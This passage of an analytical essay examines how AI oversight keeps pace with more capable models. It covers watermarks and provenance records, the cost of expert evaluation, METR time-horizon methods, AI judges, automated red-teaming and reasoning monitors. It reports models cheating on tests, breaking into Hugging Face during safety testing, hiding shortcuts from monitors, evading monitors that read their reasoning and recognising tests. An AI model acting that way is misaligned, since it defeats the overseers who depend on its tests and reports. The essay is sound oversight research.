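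The Deepfake-Eval-2024 results are two model generations old, so they can't show how well current detectors detect the output of current generators. They are still a good reason to distrust any accuracy figure that comes only from laboratory data.

### Watermarks and signed records

Watermarks and signed records don't depend on generators making mistakes. If a model wrote exactly like a person, the TV between its text and human text would be 0, and no detector could do better than chance. If the developer added a green-list watermark, the model would use far more green tokens than people do. The text could look the same to a reader without the key, but with the key it would be very different from human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that the TV can then be high and the ceiling close to 1.

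Checking a watermark like this also takes almost no compute. The software recreates the list for each token and counts how many tokens are on their lists. This takes the same number of operations however large the model is, so the compute for checking scales with model size with an exponent of 0. Developers can watermark images and audio in a similar way, by making small changes to pixels or sound that people don't notice but software can detect.

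A watermark depends on several other things:

- The developer has to add it to every version of the model. Yuan and colleagues looked for documentation on the 15 models in their study and found that most had no watermark at the time. Even where a company had announced one, they couldn't always confirm that it applied to the version they used.
- The model needs some freedom in its choice of words. A short factual answer, or code that can be written in only one way, leaves little room for a pattern.
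- The pattern has to survive whatever happens to the text later. Geng and Poibeau note that human editing may greatly weaken it.
- The key has to stay secret, because someone who can reproduce the pattern can make human writing look machine-made.

Signed provenance records document where a file came from. The main standard is C2PA, which camera makers, software companies and AI developers support. When someone takes a photograph, the camera computes a short fingerprint of the file, attaches it to a record of the device and the time, and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a single pixel has changed, the fingerprint no longer matches. Editing software can add its own signed entry describing each change, and an AI image generator can sign a record that identifies the image as generated.

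The strength of the signature depends on the security of the keys, the honesty of whoever signs, and whether websites keep the record attached, not on how realistic AI images are. A valid record is strong evidence of a file's origin, but it doesn't prove that the scene was genuine, since a camera can photograph a staged event or a screen.

A missing provenance record is informative only if most genuine files have one. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 images are real photographs and 100 are fakes without records. If 20% of the real photographs carry a signed record, the images without one include 720 real photographs and 100 fakes, so 88% of them are real, barely below the 90% for all the images. If 95% of the real photographs carry a record, only 45 lack one, and 69% of the images without a record are fakes. Provenance records therefore become much more useful as more people adopt them, regardless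 of how the generators change.

Detectors of AI-written text have so far more than kept pace with the generators, provided that their makers regularly retrain or replace them and each text is reasonably long. Detectors for images, audio and video have a weaker record, because those that did well in the laboratory failed on fakes that circulated in 2024. If AI output eventually becomes indistinguishable from human work, only watermarks and signed records will still work on a single item, and their usefulness depends on how many developers and manufacturers adopt them.

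## The cost of expert human evaluation

Software can check a watermark in seconds, but finding out what a new frontier model can do often takes people with rare skills, and progress in AI doesn't make their time cheaper. Developers and outside testers pay experts to write exam questions that models can't already answer, to complete tasks so that testers can compare an AI's results with human effort, and to grade long outputs, such as research reports, that have no answer key. Other experts search for dangerous abilities and for ways around a model's safeguards, like the red-teamers who spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking Anthropic's first classifiers.

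### The bill for a hundred tasks

The cost of timing people on a set of tasks is:

cost = tasks × repeats × hours per task × hourly rate

Suppose a tester has 100 tasks and wants three people to complete each one, at $100 an hour per person. If each task takes an hour, the bill is 100 × 3 × 1 × $100 = $30,000. If each takes 27 hours, about the longest time horizon METR had measured for a public model by November 2026, the bill is $810,000.

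Real rates vary a lot. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that METR cut the pay in its studies of software developers from $150 an hour to $50. The 27-hour tasks would cost $1.2 million at the higher rate and $405,000 at the lower one. But the lower rate affected which developers took part, making the results harder to trust.

The formula leaves out failed attempts. In the largest group of tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, about 460 attempts produced 286 usable times, or one for every 1.6 attempts. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the cost rises from $810,000 to $1.3 million.

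The tasks also have to get longer as models improve, because if a model passes every task, evaluators learn only that its limit is higher. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold each year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). One year from now, a new set of 100 tasks would then cost about $8 million, and the year after, about $80 million. For comparison, METR said in late 2025 that each of its main lines of research could use about $5 million in 2026.

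A large developer could easily pay this. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, and that spending was quadrupling each year. If it kept quadrupling, and the cost of timing people grew tenfold a year from $810,000, that cost would still take more than six years to reach 1% of Anthropic's spending. Testers can also reuse a task on every new model until it becomes too easy.

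Time will limit human evaluation sooner than money will. A 27-hour task takes one person more than three working days, and a task ten times as long takes nearly seven weeks. A 2,700-hour task, which would match the horizon in two years if the trend continued, takes more than 15 months, and by then the horizon would have grown another 20-fold. Hiring more people wouldn't help much, because METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces.

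### How METR times people

METR mostly times contractors, who have about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They work in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, it counts the task as four hours long.

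For seven research tasks, METR instead asked people to get the best result they could. It treated each task as eight hours long and set the pass mark at the average score of those who had worked for seven to nine hours. METR's own staff did the very short tasks. In total, the original study used more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work, which would cost between $126,000 and $379,000 at $50 to $150 an hour.

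To turn these times into a horizon, Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the sigmoid function. With β = 1 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 33% of 24-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. The ratio was similar for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

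In the original study, 148 of 169 tasks had measured times, and researchers estimated the other 21 from evidence such as informal trial runs and the times for similar tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that long tasks more often have guessed times than measured ones. Long tasks are also scarce. Even after METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, only 31 took at least eight hours, up from 14. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

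Measured times have problems too, because they depend on who does the task. When METR tested tasks from its own codebase, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor ten hours might therefore take an experienced employee an hour or two.

Ignoring failures also makes tasks look shorter than they are. If three people finish in four hours and three others give up after ten, METR records a four-hour task. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A more serious problem would arise if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. That could distort the doubling time as well as the horizons. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether this happened without more data from METR.

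### From 11 hours to 270

By early 2026, the best models could do all but a few of METR's tasks, so small decisions in the analysis began to affect the results. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, its time-horizon estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and changed less for older ones.

The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June had a much bigger problem. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

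| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

None of these ways of scoring cheating works well. Counting cheating as failure can make a model look too weak, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success rewards a model for breaking into the test. Leaving out those attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. At the growth rate METR later reported, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 16 months of progress.

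METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says the review didn't change its conclusions.

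Kinniment and colleagues moved to longer tasks in November. On new tasks with checkable answers, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. They did worse on tasks that required judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

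Horizons seem to be much shorter in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from differences in whose working time is used to measure task length. If the companies used their own employees' times, the difference in speed between contractors and maintainers alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18.

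As models reach the maximum score on existing tests, evaluators rely more on opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on tests that Anthropic had used to rule out a dangerous level of research ability. The company therefore asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. METR (2026) based its conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly on one programming task, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with a researcher there. This approach gives outsiders useful information but makes the result depend more on the company under evaluation. The agreement between METR and Anthropic involved no payment, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

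### Exams written by experts

Exams are cheaper than long tasks because experts write each question once and software can mark the answers. GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, cost about $100,000, or roughly $220 per question. Other experts in the same field answered 65% correctly, while skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with internet access and more than half an hour per question. GPT-4 scored 39%. Less than a year later, OpenAI's o1 scored higher than the experts on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the best questions, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92% on it.

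The experts' score on GPQA rises to 74% if their own clear mistakes don't count, so up to about a quarter of the questions in the full set could be flawed, though some of those may be very hard rather than wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam followed in January 2025, with 2,500 questions from about 1,000 contributors. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created it and offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The prizes totaled $500,000, an average of $200 per question, before any payment for staff or reviewers. Many contributors worked for the chance of a prize or a place on the author list.

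The best models in the exam's original paper scored only about 9%, partly because the makers had kept questions that leading models failed. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026, according to Anthropic's announcement.

The exam's errors make the remaining gap hard to interpret. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers estimated about 18% for a similar group of questions. If 18% of answers across the whole exam were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 82%. The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, in tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

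FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, consists of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. Leading models solved less than 2% of them at first. For the hardest tier, Epoch offered mathematicians $7,500 for a problem that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve. That was more than 30 times what a GPQA question had cost. Early checks suggested errors in about 5 to 10% of the problems.

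GPT-5.2 solved about 40% of the easier tiers in December 2025. Ten months later, OpenAI's internal model was producing results on hundreds of research problems, and Epoch now has a separate benchmark of open problems. Using open problems removes the work of preparing answers, but someone still has to check what the model writes. Each problem can also be used only once, because a published solution can end up in the next model's training data.

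### Days of access and $100,000 software flaws

Outside testers have harder tests to run, and some told Axios in July 2026 that they have only days to run them instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so they can't run large evaluations in the time they have.

A few days may not be enough to evaluate a model. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs, which should take about a day. But software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to review runs that may involve cheating, so the work takes at least one to two weeks. Models that cheat more need more of this human review.

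Developers decide whether testers get any access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side", and that this leads to short deadlines, limited access and expensive tests.

Some tests also need materials that are dangerous and expensive to buy. In the harder cybersecurity test that EquiStamp's head described to Axios, each unpublished software flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000, the same as 500 to 1,000 hours of expert work at $100 an hour. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each flaw would lose its value once the software's maker fixed it. EquiStamp would also have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested having its model find new flaws on the open internet instead, which would mean attacking other people's software.

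Even a well-funded test before release may come too late. During safety testing in July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that outsiders should test models during training, since a misaligned model could do harm before the public uses it. This would give testers more time, but they would have to test several unfinished versions of each model.

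### Ways to spend less

Testers can reduce costs by using fewer tasks. Going from 100 tasks to 25 saves three-quarters of the cost but doubles the statistical error. For a model that succeeds half the time, the margin of error grows from about 10 percentage points to about 20.

Testers can also use shorter tasks. Statisticians measure the information from a pass-or-fail test by p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. For a model with a 27-hour horizon and β = 1, a 27-hour task provides 0.25 units and a one-hour task only 0.034. But the one-hour task takes one twenty-seventh of the human time, so it provides almost four times as much information per dollar. However, the horizon estimate then depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the tasks anyone tested. The model should fail only 4% of one-hour tasks, and a few broken tasks could easily change that figure. METR gives a similar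 reason for not reporting horizons at a 99% success rate.

Tasks with checkable answers avoid the cost of human graders, but they leave out much of what researchers do. METR rated its tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", which includes features such as unclear goals or a changing environment. None scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Success rates fell by about 8 percentage points for each extra point of messiness, though models improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that it might not extend to other work.

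Hand grading can reveal differences that automatic scores miss. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and compared the results with what Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

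Estimating how long tasks take, instead of paying people to do them, removes most of the cost in the formula. But errors in the estimates can change the trend as well as individual scores. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark whose task times are experts' estimates. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's tasks for models from the same year. The experts had underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which made the older models look weaker and progress look faster. Testers can also infer a task's difficulty from which AIs solve it, as Fithian did in part, but difficulty inferred only that way doesn't measure how much human work an AI could replace.

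The remaining option is to let experts use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The group with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight. If this 1.8-fold speed-up applied to a 27-hour task, people would finish it in about 15 hours. But with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, after about three months tasks would be long enough to take 27 hours even with the speed-up.

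Experts who use AI can't provide a baseline for unaided human work, and experts willing to work without it are getting harder to find. Becker and colleagues reported that more developers were refusing to take part in METR's study because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who refused may be those who benefit most from AI, so the study probably underestimated how much it speeds up work.

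Expert human evaluation is falling behind AI models. Developers could afford far more of it, but as models become able to handle longer tasks, the tasks used to test them take people longer to complete, and testers are getting less time before each release. Cheaper methods can still track progress on work that can be checked, where models are already strongest, but they give much weaker evidence about work that requires judgement.

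## Using AI to evaluate AI

Developers can use AI to do some of the work of scarce experts. Models now grade other models' answers, search for ways to make those models fail, and check their written reasoning for signs of misconduct. These AI evaluators are far cheaper than people and improve with each generation. But the models they evaluate also improve, and both are often trained on similar data with similar methods.

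### How a model grades another model

A model judge is a language model with grading instructions. A typical set-up works like this:

1. The developer writes a rubric that lists what a good answer contains and what counts against it.
2. The judge receives the task, the rubric and either one answer to score or two answers to compare.
3. If there are two answers, software asks the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because judges tend to favour one position. If the verdict changes, the result is a tie.
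4. Experts grade a sample of the same answers, and the developer measures how often the judge agrees with them.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) popularized using language models to evaluate chatbots. It found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

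A high agreement rate means little when most answers get the same verdict. Suppose a judge and an expert each approve 90% of answers. Even if their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the judge and the expert agree on 85% of answers when chance alone would produce 82% agreement, κ is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This judge is nearly useless because it agrees with the expert barely more often than chance would produce.

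A good AI judge reduces the amount of expert grading needed but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 research reports. Experts regrade 200 of them and find that the judge wrongly passed 10% of the 200 and wrongly failed 2%. The judge's pass rate is therefore 8 points too high, and the corrected rate is 62%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Without the judge, experts would have to grade about 400 reports, twice as many, to be that precise.

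Now suppose that the judge wrongly passed 16% of the reports and wrongly failed 8%. The correction is still 8 points, but the margin of error is about 7 points, the same as with the experts' 200 grades alone. A judge that disagrees with experts a quarter of the time therefore saves no expert grading here. If newer models make subtler mistakes, a judge that used to be accurate can start to disagree with experts this often, and the developer will notice only by paying experts to grade the newer models' answers.

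### Judges that favour their own work

When Hong compared six models against Epoch AI's own standards in November 2026, the models preferred their own output to better human work. They also reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. If a judge has the same habits as the model it grades, it probably won't mark that model down for them. Epoch could see the problem because people had graded the work by hand. A developer using only model judges would have concluded that the AI's work was better.

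Removing the author's name from the work is unlikely to solve this. In the detection tests by Desai and colleagues, models recognised each other's styles, so a judge may be able to recognise its own.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges' favouritism towards their own work extends to models that resemble them. Judges gave similar models higher scores even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy.

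Any two accurate models agree most of the time, so the team needed a measure of similarity that separates shared mistakes from shared correct answers. Its measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates expected agreement from the two models' accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. With four wrong options to choose from, they pick the same one in a quarter of those cases, or 1% of all questions, so their expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 79% of questions, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.40. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

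By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. This weakens any plan that relies on several AI judges to catch what one of them misses.

### Why more judges may not help

Suppose each judge misjudges 20% of answers and a panel decides by majority. The table compares two cases. In the first, the judges' mistakes are independent. In the second, every judge misjudges the same 10% of answers and also misjudges one in nine of the rest, so each judge's total error rate is still 20%.

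| Judges on the panel | Panel's error rate, independent mistakes | Panel's error rate, half of each judge's mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

Nine AI judges together make a tenth as many errors as one if their mistakes are independent. But when judges share mistakes, no number of them can get the error rate below 10%, and most of the possible gain comes from the first few.

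A panel of AI judges can get worse even when every judge on it improves. Suppose each judge in the next generation misjudges only 15% of answers, but all of them misjudge the same 12%. A panel of nine would then have an error rate of 12.0%, up from 10.1%. These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that real panels have got worse. But a developer who tests judges one at a time would miss such a decline.

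The same study found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two had different knowledge. A developer might therefore benefit more from a judge with an unusual training history than from a larger, conventionally trained one. Such judges will be harder to find if capable models keep becoming more alike.

Human experts make different mistakes from models, which is a good reason to keep some on the panel. In the example with nine judges, an expert who reviewed every answer and caught half of the shared mistakes would cut the error rate from about 10% to 5%. Reviewing only the answers the judges disagree on would take much less of the expert's time, but it would miss every shared mistake, because the judges agree on those.

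A more skilled judge still helps. In three of the four games that Engels and colleagues set up, the overseer improved faster than its opponent. A stronger judge can also follow longer and more technical work. But how far this offsets a stronger model under oversight depends on how many mistakes the two models share, which a developer can't learn from the judge's accuracy alone.

### Searching for failures

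Shared blind spots matter less when the evaluator has to find failures, because a person can usually confirm the ones it finds. In automated red-teaming, one model tries to make another break its rules, a grader decides whether the attempt succeeded, and the first model uses the result to choose its next attempt. This process can run continuously.

Anthropic has used an automated attacker to find ways around its safeguards, work it also pays outsiders to do through bug bounties. The company compared the system with its 2026 bounties and declared the project complete in October. Here compute replaces outside human effort, which supports symmetric scaling because a developer can rebuild the attacker from each new model.

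The comparison has limits, though. Anthropic built the system, ran the bounties and decided what counted as complete. Bounty participants also have limited time and work for a particular prize, so a system that matches them may not match a determined attacker with months to spend. Different searchers can also find different things.

To estimate how many flaws remain, a developer needs to know how many flaws people and the automated system both found, not just which side found more. Suppose people find 20 flaws, the system finds 50, and 16 are on both lists. The system has found 80% of the flaws that people found. If it has also found 80% of all flaws, there are 50 / 0.8, or about 62, in total. The two lists contain 54 different flaws, so about eight remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if some flaws are easy for both sides to find,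 because the system then finds a larger share of the flaws people found than of all flaws. This would probably happen with an AI attacker that learned from published human attacks.

More compute allows more attempts, but this helps only with failures that the attacking model has some chance of finding. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, 200,000 attempts have an 86% chance of at least one success, and a million are almost certain to produce one.

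The grader also makes mistakes. If it wrongly reports success in 0.1% of a million failed attempts, people have to review 1,000 false reports, which takes 167 hours at ten minutes each. The auditors that Rosu and Wang trained learned to manufacture alarming findings when the reward encouraged it. Automated search therefore moves much of the human work from finding failures to checking them, which is usually easier.

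The compute needed to find failures could grow quickly. Suppose the next model and the AI attacker testing it each take ten times as much compute to run, and better safeguards make successful attacks ten times rarer. Finding one failure then takes 100 times as much compute, so search compute grows with the square of the compute needed to run the model. This growth matters less because the developer searches once per model, not once per conversation. If developers increase training text in proportion to the model's parameters, training compute also grows 100-fold, and the search would remain a constant share of it.

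### Designing new tests

Someone also has to decide what to test for. As part of the November 2026 study by Kinniment and colleagues, METR had AI models design new evaluations, which its researchers scored.

METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The summary also says METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The higher rating and the staff's view could both be true if a design can be competent enough to clear the bar without being one METR would want to run. The models improved within a year but had not replaced METR's own test designers.

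A useful evaluation has to measure something that matters, resist cheating, and be hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones. To check that it does, its designer may need to run it on several models and sometimes wait for the next generation. This makes it hard to train models by trial and error to design tests. Models are much better at filling in a test plan than at deciding what it should cover, so developers can avoid part of the problem by choosing the target themselves, as Anthropic did when it gave models a written list of topics and had them write thousands of examples for its classifiers.

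METR's models also scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. This is relevant to safety because an evaluator of alignment research often has to judge an argument that has no answer key, such as a case that a training method won't produce a deceptive model. METR (2026) used similar material when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, taking one of its five tasks from a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings.

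Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish how fast models are improving at hard-to-verify tasks, Newsroom America reports. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Models that reason in writing produce far more text than people can read, so developers have other models read it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5. The review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR warned that extending this approach to rapidly improving models would take considerable work.

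*Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, an October 2025 study, found that using a larger monitor helps up to a point, but that stronger models are harder to catch. Even the strongest models it monitored were much smaller than its largest monitor, but a developer monitoring a frontier model has no monitor several times stronger.

The study also shows what makes reasoning hard to read. The researchers trained models on math problems with one of two loopholes. In one version, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as the problem's number. In the other, the grading program accepted any negative number. Some models learned to write normal-looking reasoning and then add a minus sign to the final answer, which left almost no evidence for the monitor to detect.

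When a harder version of the hint required several steps of arithmetic, the model wrote those steps down, and the largest monitor could catch it using the hint. This suggests that written reasoning is most informative when a model can't misbehave without it. As models learn to do more without writing, fewer kinds of misbehaviour will require written reasoning.

### Measuring effort instead of reading

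The same researchers tried cutting off the model's reasoning at several points and forcing it to answer immediately, a method that doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. A model that solves a hard problem without cheating usually needs most of its reasoning to get the answer right, but one that has found a loophole can give an answer that earns the reward early in its reasoning.

For each cut-off point, the method measures the average reward over several answers, then takes the area under the resulting curve. Here is an invented example:

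| Share of the reasoning kept | Reward, honest model | Reward, model using a loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Area under the curve | 0.33 | 0.95 |

The researchers flagged a response if its area exceeded the same model's average before training. In one set of mathematics tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, this method reached an F1 score of almost 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a monitor that read the reasoning. In the matching code tests, the method scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

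The guarded model runs the whole check itself, so the developer doesn't need a stronger monitor. But the method takes a lot of compute. With ten cut-off points and five answers of 20 tokens at each, it generates 1,000 extra tokens, which doubles the output for a response with 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The overhead stays near 100% however large the model becomes, so the compute needed for the check grows in proportion to the model's own (an exponent of 1). To keep the overhead at 5%, a developer could check only one response in 20.

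The method also assumes that solving a problem honestly takes written reasoning. If a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, its honest answer looks the same as a shortcut. The researchers acknowledge that the method is meant for tasks that need written reasoning, and that unnecessarily long reasoning could raise the scores. Stronger models will solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the method may raise more false alarms on them unless developers keep finding harder problems.

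### Capability and readability

More capable models could be easier to read if better reasoning came with clearer writing. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested this by training two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on tasks whose answers a program could check. The reward depended only on correct answers and format, so nothing directly encouraged clear reasoning.

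The researchers put hints in the models' prompts and had a monitor with 32 billion parameters judge from the reasoning whether a hint had affected the answer. They scored readability by multiplying two rates:

readability = share of affected answers detected × share of unaffected answers cleared

If a monitor detects 80% of the affected answers and clears 75% of the others, the score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing.

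Readability often rose early in training and then levelled off or fell. Its correlation with performance was weak and inconsistent. For the smaller model, it was positive in mathematics but often negative in other subjects. For the larger one, it was negative in mathematics and positive in coding. These models got better at their tasks without reliably becoming easier to monitor.

How the developer trains a model seems to matter more. The table shows the smaller model's average readability after training on mathematics in different ways.

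| What the researchers varied | Setting | Average readability |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of a training response | 4,096 tokens | 0.36 |
| | 6,144 tokens | 0.34 |
| | 8,192 tokens | 0.29 |
| Difficulty of the training problems | Easy | 0.39 |
| | Medium | 0.36 |
| | Hard | 0.21 |

Allowing longer responses made the model slightly better at its tasks and harder to monitor. This is worrying because frontier developers also train models to reason at length. The result for hard problems is less informative because the model rarely solved them and so learned little. A stronger model might learn more. Both models were also harder to monitor on harder test questions, where a developer would want monitoring to be easier.

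In one encouraging result, further training on following precise instructions raised the larger model's peak readability from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller one's from 0.42 to 0.57. But Xiong and colleagues found that readability tended to rise when a model's answers drew more on the prompt and less on the reasoning. A model could therefore score high by describing the prompt's influence well, even if its written reasoning didn't produce the answer.

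Experiments on such small models can't settle what happens in the largest ones, but recent reports about the largest models suggest the same thing. Late in 2026, reports described the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as harder to monitor than its predecessor's. According to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to solve harder problems without writing down its reasoning fits the same pattern.

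A larger monitor can't catch misconduct in a model's reasoning if the model doesn't write it there. If a model leaves out a fifth of its misconduct, even a perfect reader of its reasoning catches at most 80%. The developer has to look for the rest elsewhere, for example in the model's actions or, with natural language autoencoders, in its activations. In *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR set out to establish scaling laws for automated monitors. Its early finding is that a monitor's success depends on its time horizon relative to that of the model it monitors. This is a start, but a law based on the monitor's skill alone would fail if models wrote down less of what they were doing.

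### A training accident at Google

Developers can also make reasoning less informative by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, from October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

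The model had learned to stop mentioning some of its shortcuts, so a developer who counted only the ones it mentioned would have greatly overestimated how well the penalty worked. A more capable monitor reading the same text might also have missed the others, because the text no longer contained evidence of them. Google could measure the change because it had another way to identify shortcuts.

Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and OpenAI has a similar policy. But these policies protect only against direct pressure. A model may also learn to write less revealing reasoning because shorter reasoning saves tokens, or because habits it learns when its final answers are graded carry over to its reasoning. No developer can remove all these pressures while training the model to be useful.

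### Models that recognise a test

Judging, attacking and monitoring a model all become harder if it recognises that it is being tested. The judge then grades unusually good behaviour, the automated attacker finds fewer of the failures that real users would encounter, and the monitor reads reasoning that the model may have written for an evaluator. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of this awareness in that model than in its predecessor. A stronger evaluator can make tests more realistic, but a stronger model is also better at noticing small differences between a test and real use.

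Stronger AI evaluators therefore keep up with stronger models best when searching for failures, because people can confirm what the evaluators find and developers can run more attempts. In grading, evaluators help only to the extent that their mistakes differ from those of the models they grade, and the evidence suggests that capable models are becoming more alike. Monitoring a model's written reasoning has the weakest prospects of the three, because its value depends mainly on what the model writes down, and the newest models can do more without writing out their reasoning.
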